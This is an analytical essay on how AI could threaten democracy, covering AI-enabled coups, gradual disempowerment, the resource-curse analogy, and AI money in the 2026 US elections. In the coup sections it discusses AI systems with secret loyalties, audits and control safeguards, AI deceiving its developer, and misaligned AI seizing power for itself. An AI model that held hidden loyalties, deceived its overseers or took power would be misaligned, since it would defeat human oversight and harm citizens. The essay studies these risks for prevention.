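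The other reason is that the result might last a long time. A conventional dictator has to keep his supporters satisfied, and eventually he dies. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce could replace even his closest allies, and Davidson and colleagues think AI systems could keep pursuing his goals indefinitely. A coup in the country that led the world in AI might also give him power over other countries. Davidson considers this more worrying than terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He argues that very few people want to kill everyone, whereas many want more power, and some of those will have a lot of control over AI.

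Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, about the same as his estimate for AI takeover, and called the figure "very made up". The show notes to another interview with him, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, give 10 percent over the next 30 years without naming a country. In explaining his reasoning, he suggested two uncertain steps at about 40 percent each, which gives 16 percent, and said the total should perhaps be higher because a company and a head of state offer separate routes. His estimate is best read as a judgment that the risk is neither negligible nor likely. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* is not an independent second opinion, since it draws largely on the Forethought report.

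### The safeguards, and who could remove them

The proposals combine rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce the rules, and ways of spreading information and control. Several of the rules belong in a model specification, a document in which a developer describes how its AI systems are meant to behave.

| Safeguard | Who would adopt it | How easily a leader could remove it |
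|---|---|---|
| Model specifications under which AI follows the law and refuses to help with coups or secret loyalties | Developers | Fairly easily while they remain internal company policy |
| Guardrails, audits for secret loyalties, and security that also binds senior executives | Developers | Possible, but harder if the measures are well established and cost little productivity |
| Sharing information, capabilities and decisions with staff, auditors, legislators and others | Developers | Other powerful people would lose by it and could resist |
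| Contract terms that limit how government may use AI | Developers and governments | A government cannot change them alone |
| Stronger oversight of AI developers | Governments | A company cannot remove it alone |
| No partisan use of government AI, several suppliers of military AI, and no single person in command of enough of it for a coup | Governments | Hard if these are laws, easier if they are only policies |

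Davidson and colleagues also want legal protection for whistleblowers. They advise governments not to merge AI development into one national project unless other risks make it necessary. AI safety researchers disagree about whether those risks make it necessary.

A president and an AI company's chief executive acting together could get around the safeguards that one leader cannot remove alone, because contract terms restrain the government and oversight restrains the company. Government pressure on the company might also be enough. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that AI companies could be in a weak position to refuse if the executive branch demanded AI without guardrails.

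Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures. They still expect the measures to help, because many people would seize power only if it were easy, and the measures make easy opportunities rarer. They also point out that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to stage a coup, so even powerful people have a reason to support the measures now.

Competition between developers would provide a further check. Davidson believes two independent companies would give much of the benefit, since each could audit the other's systems for secret loyalties. An army could let one company's AI control a robot and give the other company's AI the power to shut it down.

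Davidson advises avoiding the word "coup" in some settings, because it sounds extreme and seems like an accusation against particular people. He suggests "system integrity" for work against secret loyalties, and "checks and balances", "rule of law" or "democratic robustness" for work against executive coups. Some AI safety work on coups may therefore appear under names similar to "democratic resilience".

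### Objections

Arms makers are an obvious comparison for an AI company that might seize power. Filan asked whether any arms maker had ever used its own weapons to stage a coup, and Davidson knew of no case. He explained that arms makers need soldiers to use the weapons, and that several suppliers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company could act without other suppliers. Davidson's explanation is reasonable, but it makes the risk of a corporate coup depend heavily on how concentrated the AI industry becomes.

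Davidson is himself unsure about corporate coups, because a real automated army would consist of hundreds of different AI systems controlling different equipment, and a developer may find it very hard to keep them all secretly under its control. Military contractors would review the designs, and armies already look for foreign sabotage. This difficulty matters much less for a head of state, who can demand loyalty openly. A power grab by a head of state is therefore the better supported scenario, and it is also closer to the democratic backsliding that political scientists already study.

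A company that makes its AI secretly loyal would have reason to fear that the AI is deceiving the company too. Davidson thinks this would deter only some plotters, because the company could have its own tests that the AI has not learned to pass, and it may already have judged the system safe enough to sell. But he conceded to Filan that someone planning a coup would want to spread the AI through the army faster than a cautious company would, so a real fear of misaligned AI should hold them back.

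Some readers have argued that preventing coups could be harmful. Davidson has written that the work would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, though he has also argued that it might be worse. Suppose the one-tenth figure is right and an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future. A human takeover would then destroy 10 percent of that value. If it also ended the race that makes AI takeover likely, it would avoid a probability *p* of losing everything, so it would be a net gain whenever *p* was above 10 percent. Davidson's own estimate of the probability of AI takeover is about 10 percent, which is at that threshold.

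However, a coup leader would have to trust AI to seize power for him, and he could not easily use people to supervise it, because most people would oppose him. Misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. If the AI did hand him power, alignment was probably going well and AI takeover was unlikely anyway. On this view, a human coup mostly replaces futures in which nobody takes over, and the calculation above overstates the coup's benefit. The objection still has some force, because a measure that makes coups less likely could make AI takeover more likely. Audits reduce both risks, but other safeguards need checking one by one to see whether they do too.

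Warnings about coups might also encourage leaders to act first. A politician who fears that the other side will seize power could install allies at the AI companies or speed up the race with China. The report's defenders answer that very few people can end up in the winning group and that allies often turn on each other, so it is safer to join everyone else in preventing any coup. But leaders do not always reason this way. During the Cold War, both the United States and the Soviet Union supported dictators whose loyalty was doubtful.

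Davidson had the most trouble answering an objection to making AI always follow the law. Filan observed that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and that some countries might be better off if parts of them could break away. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. He considered having AI follow what the Supreme Court would decide if its judges were acting in good faith, which would at least stop the court from using the rule to stage its own coup. But once a country automates its army, the design of the AI systems will already determine whom they support in a constitutional crisis. If California declared independence illegally, with most of the country in favour, a military AI would have to take a side or stand aside, and standing aside could also decide the outcome.

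## The case that citizens lose influence even if nobody seizes power

Preventing coups might not be enough to keep a democracy responsive to its citizens. Some researchers argue that governments look after people largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, citizens could lose their influence while elections continue and nobody breaks the law.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which gave it its usual name. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. Companies and governments only have to keep choosing whatever is cheaper or works better for this to happen. It doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a plot by people or AI systems.

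### Why governments respond to citizens

People influence large institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes. Kulveit and colleagues think an even more important source of influence may be that institutions can't function without human labour and thought. For example, a government that wants tax revenue has a reason to build schools even if no voter asks for them. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

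In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. The economy therefore consists mostly of people producing things for other people. If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and their spending would have less effect on what companies produce.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to taxes, security and law. A state that taxes AI profits has less reason to invest in its people's skills. A government that relies on human police and soldiers is limited in how badly it can treat the population they come from, and replacing them with AI could remove that limit. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. AI systems might instead draft and interpret laws too complex for most people to follow.

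This argument has some historical support. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, reports that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed mass armies and the taxes to fund them. Employers' need for educated workers may also have helped, but von Knebel notes that the benefits of education take decades to appear and are spread widely, so a single factory owner had little to gain from supporting it.

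Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, the country is prosperous, crime is low and public services work well. Politicians still make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. In the more extreme one, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. The milder outcome is harder to recognise as a failure of democracy, because indices that rate elections, freedoms and formal checks on the executive might hardly change.

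### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by comparing AI with oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". Many resource-rich countries are "rentier states", which get most of their income from a resource rather than from taxing their citizens, so they have less to gain from educating people or giving them a say in government.

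Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace most workers to have the same effect. Such AI takes a lot of capital to build, few organisations would control it, and it would earn money without needing many people. Governments and companies would then lose any incentive to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse". Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools.

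Drago and Laine suggest that the curse would have begun if rich countries came to depend on taxes from AI companies about as much as some countries depend on natural resources. They put the share of state revenue that comes from natural resources at about 30 percent in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022.

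But oil states vary a great deal. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in places like Oman to credible threats of revolt. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which also uses the comparison, claims that most people in states such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

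Oman is still an autocracy, so its people gained much better living conditions without gaining political power. A generous state after automation could leave its citizens in the same position. Drago and Laine also doubt that a regime's fear of revolt would protect people for long, because the regime can return to repression, and AI surveillance and autonomous drones would make an uprising easier to stop.

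AI differs from oil in ways that could make the resource curse stronger. It doesn't run out, so a state has less reason to diversify its economy. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials whom oil states still need. But AI developers, unlike the owners of oil fields, have competitors trying to build a better product, and this competition might keep any of them from earning oil-like profits. This weakens the comparison for AI companies more than for governments, because if the gains went to chipmakers or to businesses that use AI instead, the tax revenue would still come from companies rather than workers.

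### Why rulers provide public goods

Selectorate theory makes this argument more precise. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader can buy the support of a small coalition with private rewards such as cash and contracts. Rewarding every member of a large coalition this way is too expensive, so the leader has to offer public goods such as schools, roads and courts.

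A hypothetical country has a million adults and a budget of $1 billion. If the ruler spends it all on public services, each adult gets a benefit worth $3,000, whether or not they belong to the coalition. If he hands out the money instead, only coalition members get a share.

| Size of winning coalition | Private reward per member | Public services per member | What the coalition prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
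| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000 | Private rewards |
| 500,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | Public services |

The preference changes at about 333,000 members ($1 billion ÷ $3,000). In the full theory, rulers can mix the two kinds of spending, but a larger coalition still moves them toward public goods.

In an autocracy, AI could shrink the coalition directly by replacing the officers and officials whose support the ruler needs. It is less clear why the coalition would shrink in a democracy, where it is roughly the set of voters needed to win an election, since people who lose their jobs keep their votes. As long as votes decide who governs, selectorate theory suggests that governments would keep providing public goods to people they don't need as workers. The argument for expecting gradual disempowerment in democracies therefore also needs an explanation of how votes could stop mattering.

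The evidence for the theory is disputed. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) re-estimated the main results of the book in which Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tested the theory, and found that the most important ones did not hold up. They concluded that coalition size appeared to have a strong effect only because the statistical method was biased and because large coalitions and democracy tend to go together. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), two of whom helped create the theory, still find that coalition size has larger effects on public goods and freedoms than a leader's time in office does. If Clarke and Stone are right, coalition size is a poor guide to what automation would do, and the survival of democratic institutions may matter more.

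### When elites concede democracy

Leaders also have to worry that people outside the coalition may revolt. They can appease these people with more public goods, or restrict the freedoms that help them organise, such as freedom of assembly and information. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that the choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from.

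The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a well-known model of the same choice. Elites facing unrest could promise to treat people better, but once the unrest had passed they could break the promise, so people have little reason to believe it. Extending the vote makes the concession more credible because it gives people a lasting way to enforce it. In simplified form, elites concede democracy when both of these conditions hold:

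- Revolt is a credible threat, meaning that people expect to do better by revolting than by accepting the current order and its promises.
- *D* < *K*, where *D* is what elites expect to lose under democracy, mainly through redistribution, and *K* is the cost of repression.

The cost of repression (*K*) is the cost of force (*F*) plus the output lost when people strike or refuse to cooperate (*L*), so *K* = *F* + *L*. The figures below are invented and assume the threat of revolt remains credible throughout.

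| Situation | *F* | *L* | *K* | *D* | What elites choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 | 30 | 50 | 30 | Concede |
| AI makes policing cheaper | 10 | 30 | 40 | 30 | Concede |
| AI replaces striking workers | 20 | 5 | 25 | 30 | Repress |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 | Repress |

In this example, replacing strikers changes the outcome, but cheaper policing alone does not. Other numbers could reverse that result. AI could also remove the first condition, a credible threat of revolt, by making people expect a revolt to fail. Elites would then have no need to concede anything.

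The cost of democracy to elites, *D*, could also change. Von Knebel argues that greater inequality would raise it by giving elites more to lose from redistribution. But if AI made them vastly richer, providing everyone else with a good standard of living would take a smaller share of their wealth. They might then do so willingly, though this wouldn't necessarily give people any power.

Von Knebel reports that Acemoglu and Robinson explain democratisation in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as an effort by elites to prevent social unrest. Earl Grey, Britain's prime minister, said his electoral reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Gun ownership is a weak test of Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation,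 however, because unarmed people can also threaten a regime through strikes and mass protest.

A more serious limitation is that this version of the model explains why elites give away some of their power. In an established democracy, citizens already have the vote, and someone would have to take it from them or make it matter less. The conditions that produced democracy may not be the ones that sustain it. Von Knebel treats how democracies arise separately from how they survive, and argues that automation could also remove advantages that have helped them survive, such as more motivated armies and better use of dispersed information.

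### How elections could continue but matter less

80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration covers the power grabs that concern Forethought, but it also describes economic and epistemic ways that citizens could lose influence without one. If AI companies provided most government revenue, politicians would have strong reasons to cater to them. The economy might also change so quickly that elections every few years would have little effect on it. In a more extreme case, one country or company could become richer than the rest of the world combined, and existing institutions might be unable to carry out decisions it opposed. 80,000 Hours calls all of these economic routes quite speculative.

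The epistemic routes weaken people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. Companies and governments could hide what their AI can do, and events could move too fast for anyone without the best systems to follow. People may come to depend on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, whether by design or not. Companies could also use AI to tailor lobbying to each legislator. 80,000 Hours says researchers have studied these routes less than the others, and doubts that these routes alone would lead to extreme power concentration.

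In the profile's fictional scenario, a US president proposes blocking a merger between two AI companies, Apex and Paradox. A government council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems, predict economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked. Citizens ask their AI advisers about the merger, and the advisers, mostly versions of the two companies' models, argue that it serves the national interest. The proposal is quietly dropped. Apex and Paradox executives eventually have enough power to take over the council but don't need to.

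Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, gave another example in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, political parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the best state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few people decide foreign policy and investment.

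These scenarios add a step that selectorate theory leaves out. In them, the winning coalition still consists of millions of voters, but those voters choose among candidates acceptable to the companies and know little about the decisions that matter most. The scenarios depend on AI becoming much more capable. Hadshar said that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme power concentration, only about a moderate kind.

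Voters might also react before any of this happened. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment could lead voters to demand an interruption while they still had the power to get one. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that countries would fear falling behind their rivals. Whether voters reacted in time would probably depend on how suddenly people lost their jobs. If jobs disappeared slowly, voters would have longer to respond but less reason to treat the losses as an emergency.

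### Pensioners and Norway

Pensioners are a counterexample to the claim that people need to work to have political influence. Most have stopped working, yet they vote, and governments in many democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. Drago and Laine themselves say that states care about people because people provide a return on investment and because they can affect who holds power, including by voting. Pensioners show that the second reason can be strong without the first.

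One reply is that pensioners live among workers. Many younger people support pensions because they expect to retire and have retired parents. Pensioners can also say that they earned their benefits through years of work, and the government still needs the workers whose taxes fund those benefits. A country in which nobody worked would lack all of these supports. The example shows that voting can protect a large group that doesn't work, but not that it would protect a whole population whose work nobody needed.

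Norway is the better test because the whole country received a large income from a resource. It has remained a democracy and saved much of the money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and had an effective civil service and little corruption. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

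That finding is encouraging for today's established democracies, because they would face automation with their institutions already in place. Drago and Laine answer that few countries are as well governed as Norway and that such institutions take a long time to build. Norway also still needs its people. If oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue, around 70 percent comes from other sources, and Norwegians still staff the government, the police and the army. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work, but no country has yet tested whether a democracy can survive when it doesn't need that work at all.

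### Sharing income and ownership

Most safeguards against AI-enabled coups would do little about gradual disempowerment. Even if auditors found no secret loyalties in any AI system and every system followed the law, people could still lose their economic importance. Kulveit and colleagues stress that gradual disempowerment can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its users ask.

The most direct response is to tax AI and distribute the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, and argues that governments should enact the tax before they lose the incentive.

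Supporters of redistribution often overlook that if most people live on state payments, the state gains economic power over them just as they lose theirs over the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because solving the economic problem makes people depend more on the government continuing to act in their interest. Drago and Laine argue that competition between countries would discourage each from taxing its AI companies heavily to pay for a basic income.

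Sharing ownership could avoid part of this problem. People who own a stake in the AI economy would have an income that doesn't depend on each year's budget, and perhaps a vote on how companies use their AI systems. But owners still need the state to protect their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shares in today's leading companies could likewise lose their importance, so an ownership scheme would have to keep giving people a stake in whatever replaced those companies.

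Drago and Laine would first try to keep people economically useful for longer. They favour AI tools that workers direct over AI agents that replace them, and want small businesses to be able to adapt models to their local knowledge. They also want government crash programmes for defences against cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, so that fear of catastrophe doesn't lead governments to centralise AI. They hope ownership will have become widespread by the time human labour loses its value.

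In April 2025, they expected people working with AI to outperform AI alone for at least a few years. They wrote that, on the trends of the time, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete software tasks that take a person a month with 80 percent reliability, and longer before it could do vaguer work that depends on context. But they thought breakthroughs in algorithms would very likely speed up progress, so the period may be shorter than those trends implied.

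To measure this loss of influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and AI's share of GDP as distinct from the shares of labour and capital. These measures could reveal losses that ratings of elections miss. The researchers also suggest giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests, and requiring AI systems used in law and government to produce work that people can understand.

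Limits on AI would cost money, and companies would have an incentive to evade them. A country that adopted them alone might fall behind economically, and the strongest economies would then be in the states where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

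## The case for strengthening democratic institutions first

Many people who worry about AI and democracy think that courts, parliaments, parties and the press have been losing strength or public trust since well before AI, and that AI adds to the strain. They conclude that repairing these institutions is more urgent than any technical safeguard.

This argument requires much less capable AI than Forethought's coup scenarios do. It assumes that AI agents, systems that can carry out long sequences of actions toward a goal, will be able to do most computer work about as well as a competent or expert person, and that people will still choose the tasks and supervise the work. Someone who doubts that AI will ever outperform the best human experts can therefore accept most of the argument. Its supporters ask which features of AI agents would make particular harms or benefits to democracy more likely,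 without forecasting whether AI will help or harm democracy overall.

### Why elections are too narrow a test

Supporters of the institutional view think two tests of AI's effect on democracy miss too much: whether it turns democracies into autocracies, and whether it changes election results. Citizens can lose much of their influence while fair elections continue. Election results also have so many causes that it is very hard to isolate the effect of one technology. Campaigns copy each other's tools, so an unfair advantage in one election may be gone by the next. Changing people's votes is also difficult. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 randomised experiments on political advertising and found small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience.

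They prefer to judge AI by two democratic values, citizens' participation in public decisions and freedom. Participation has value in itself, because people learn from it and show how strongly they feel, but citizens also need to delegate to representatives and officials who have time and expertise. Freedom includes the freedom to speak, associate, vote and stand for office, as well as a people's collective freedom to shape the terms on which they live together. If foreign banks dictated an elected government's budget, for example, its citizens would have little collective freedom even if every election were fair.

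A standard this broad makes the claim that AI has harmed democracy harder to disprove, since there is no agreed measure of collective freedom.

### Four problems that AI could make worse

The first problem is economic decline and inequality. Voters whose lives are improving tend to avoid political risks, while voters who think they are losing ground are more willing to support a leader who promises drastic change, even one who attacks democratic institutions. Rau and Stokes (2025) found income inequality to be a strong predictor of democratic erosion. After China joined the World Trade Organization, many American manufacturing jobs moved there, and the resulting discontent helped create support for such leaders in the Midwest. AI agents could cause similar job losses and discontent among office workers. This danger differs from gradual disempowerment because it comes from how people might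 vote, rather than from their losing influence.

But economic discontent hurts whoever is in office, including leaders who weaken democracy. V-Dem had recorded a steep decline in American democracy under the sitting president, and in November 2026 voters angry about the cost of living turned against his party. Discontent therefore threatens democracy mainly when challengers are less committed to it than incumbents.

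The second problem is the public sphere, where people get information and argue about politics. People see a great deal of false content online and often can't tell it from the truth, although some well-known fears about social media have held up poorly, such as the idea that algorithms trap everyone in a "filter bubble" of opinions they agree with. Many people also believe that their opponents have been manipulated, which makes them less willing to listen. Older bots were easy to expose, but an AI agent could defend a false claim with arguments and sources. If people can't tell whether they are arguing with a person, many may stop taking part.

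The third problem is corporate capture. Companies can influence elected governments through donations and lobbying. They also make many of the rules that people live under online, and would make more if everyone used an agent from a large technology company to shop, read the news and deal with officials. Real competition between agents would limit this power, because people could switch.

AI could also make the companies much richer. Americans earn over $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. These five companies could double their revenue by capturing about 16.5 percent of those earnings. This assumes that employers would pay as much for an AI agent as for the worker it replaced. Competition between AI companies would push the price down, and much of the gain would then go to employers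 and their customers.

The fourth problem, "autocratic legalism", is the use of legal means to dismantle the checks on a leader. The political scientist Javier Corrales used the term for Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, and Viktor Orbán's Hungary is the best-known recent example. Such leaders win an election, then take control of the courts and pressure the media and universities, mostly without openly breaking the law. They learn from their counterparts in other countries. AI can already recognise a face in a video or transcribe a phone call. An AI agent could combine many such sources, pick out people who oppose the government and start legal proceedings against them.

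### AI money in the 2026 US elections

Corporate capture is the easiest of the four to check against recent events, because AI companies, executives and investors spent heavily on the US elections of November 2026. Most of their reported spending on congressional races went through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not be spent on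 elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

The published totals differ widely, partly because they count different things:

- **Donations:** Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors.
- **Spending by the two networks:** NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. These add up to at least $117 million, despite the headline.
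- **Spending on Congress:** Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that found $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The last figure is the best one for congressional races because it doesn't rely on a network's own count. State races explain some of the gap between $79 million and $117 million. For instance, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state contests. The figures above should not include that money, unless the donation total covers money that Meta later handed over.

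Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, ran for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent opponent without gaining an ally. Its spending may still have shown other politicians the risk of opposing the AI industry. The crypto industry had used its money in the same way in 2024.

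The networks then mostly avoided close races. Shortly before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future's record is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

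Her defeat is weak evidence that AI money doesn't work, because it was a bad year for Republicans generally. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) reports that Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and that only two of the 40 candidates whom Musk backed with $100,000 or more won. Musk's companies develop AI too, so counting his donations as AI money would multiply the total, but he supported Republicans generally rather than a position on AI. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that $64 million of the crypto industry's $166 million in spending went on a failed attempt to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

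Voters' views probably limited the industry's influence more than the losses did. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In a report NDTV Profit published, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would fear those voters more than pro-AI spending. Some of the politicians Leading the Future supported had also disappointed it, including Byron Donalds, who won in Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

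Still, money can buy influence without changing who wins. Most US legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so an industry can stop a bill with a minority of friendly senators. In Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center predicted that the spending would bring results once the new Congress took office. Voters may also find it hard to hold the industry to account, because Leading the Future planned advertisements on subjects such as immigration that might not mention AI. Because people in the AI industry fund both networks, companies also help decide which disagreements about AI voters hear, even when some of those companies ask for stricter rules. The 2026 results are good evidence that AI companies cannot yet buy elections, but only how the new Congress handles AI bills will show whether they bought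 influence.

### Threats that are newer

Some dangers come from automating what nobody could automate before, as AI companions do when people talk to them as friends or partners. Earlier mass persuasion relied on sending people messages, which usually had little effect. People often change their minds for someone they trust and want to please, but building that trust used to take too much human time to do on a large scale. A manipulator could now start a friendship and then hand it over to AI, or have AI pose as a person from the beginning.

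Political manipulation is hardest to guard against when the relationship it exploits began honestly, as when someone knowingly befriends an AI companion and a new owner later buys the company and uses the relationship to steer its customers' politics. It is still unclear how well this would work. People become attached to AI companions, but testing whether the attachment could change their politics would be difficult and possibly unethical.

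AI agents could also make cyberattacks cheaper. An attack on payment systems, private records or voting technology would damage a country's ability to govern itself, and so far authoritarian states have used such attacks against democracies more effectively than democracies have used them against authoritarian states. Defenders will have AI too, but even if it helps them more than attackers on average, organisations that neglect their security will be more exposed.

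The last of these threats overlaps with the case about coups. Leaders often gain extra powers in emergencies, and AI might create emergencies, for example by helping a terrorist group build a weapon. Leaders could also use competition with another country over AI as a reason to restrict freedoms at home. A leader whose civil service consisted largely of obedient AI agents could use emergency powers with little resistance. Davidson and colleagues expect a similar effect from AI that is openly loyal to one person.

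### AI agents that serve citizens

The same technology could help citizens defend themselves. An agent that worked only for its user could replace a platform's algorithm in choosing what news to show, and could warn the user about manipulation by an AI companion. It could also hide the user's online activity from companies and governments. Someone facing a lawsuit meant to silence them could get expert help cheaply. Civil society groups could use agents to consult millions of members or to take part in official proceedings that they lack the staff to join.

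Supporters of this idea would keep some tasks for people. If an agent speaks for members of a minority shut out of a discussion, those people still aren't taking part. Citizens who argue with one another may also come to see an issue less selfishly, which they wouldn't do if their agents negotiated for them. Collective decisions need simple, open procedures so that the losing side can see how it lost. Very few citizens could check a decision by a large AI model, even if its developer published the whole model.

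These agents depend on wide access to capable AI. Many companies can now build strong models, and the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen quickly. But access to the best systems may narrow, as Davidson and colleagues expect. A cheap agent might be good enough to contest a parking fine but too weak to compete with a government's much stronger one. It is also unclear who would pay for agents that serve only their users, since a company that earns money from advertising would have other interests.

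For this reason, supporters see such agents as an addition to stronger institutions. They also want new limits on government surveillance, and would make companies offering AI companions prove their products don't manipulate people. Governments would need to decide which public tasks AI may perform, since existing law assumes that a person will carry them out.

### What has protected democracies in the past

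If the remedy is mainly institutional, it matters which institutions protect democracies. Using data unrelated to AI, Boese and colleagues found that judicial constraints on the executive and a history of strong democratic institutions helped both to prevent backsliding and to stop it from ending in breakdown. Wealth helped only to prevent backsliding from starting. An earlier version of the study, *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020), also found that breakdown was less likely in countries with more democratic neighbours.

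The 2020 version explains the method, called a Heckman selection model. In simplified form, it has two parts:

- Backsliding begins if *aX* + *u* > 0.
- Democracy then breaks down if *bY* + *v* > 0, which researchers can observe only in countries where backsliding has begun.

*X* and *Y* are measured characteristics such as wealth and judicial constraints, *a* and *b* are the weights that the model estimates, and *u* and *v* stand for everything the researchers didn't measure. The model allows *u* and *v* to be related because countries that backslide aren't a random sample of democracies. A rich democracy that begins to backslide probably has a serious weakness that outweighed its wealth, such as a deeply divided society. If researchers simply compared rich and poor countries that were already backsliding, that unmeasured weakness could make wealth look useless.

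How well the model corrects for this depends on its assumptions, so the finding that wealth stops helping after backsliding begins is less certain than it sounds. The second stage also rests on few successes, since democracy survived in only 19 of the 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in the 2020 version.

Croissant and Lott similarly found that their index of resilience capacity predicts onset and breakdown resilience but not recovery. Together, the two studies suggest that the best time to strengthen institutions is before a leader starts to attack them.

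### Whether these findings would hold for AI

Any correlation between strong courts and democratic survival may exist because leaders who accept limits on their power leave the courts alone, not because the courts protect democracy. V-Dem's measure of judicial constraints adds to this problem because it includes whether the executive obeys court rulings. A low score may therefore reflect a leader who is already weakening democracy, rather than a weak court that failed to stop one.

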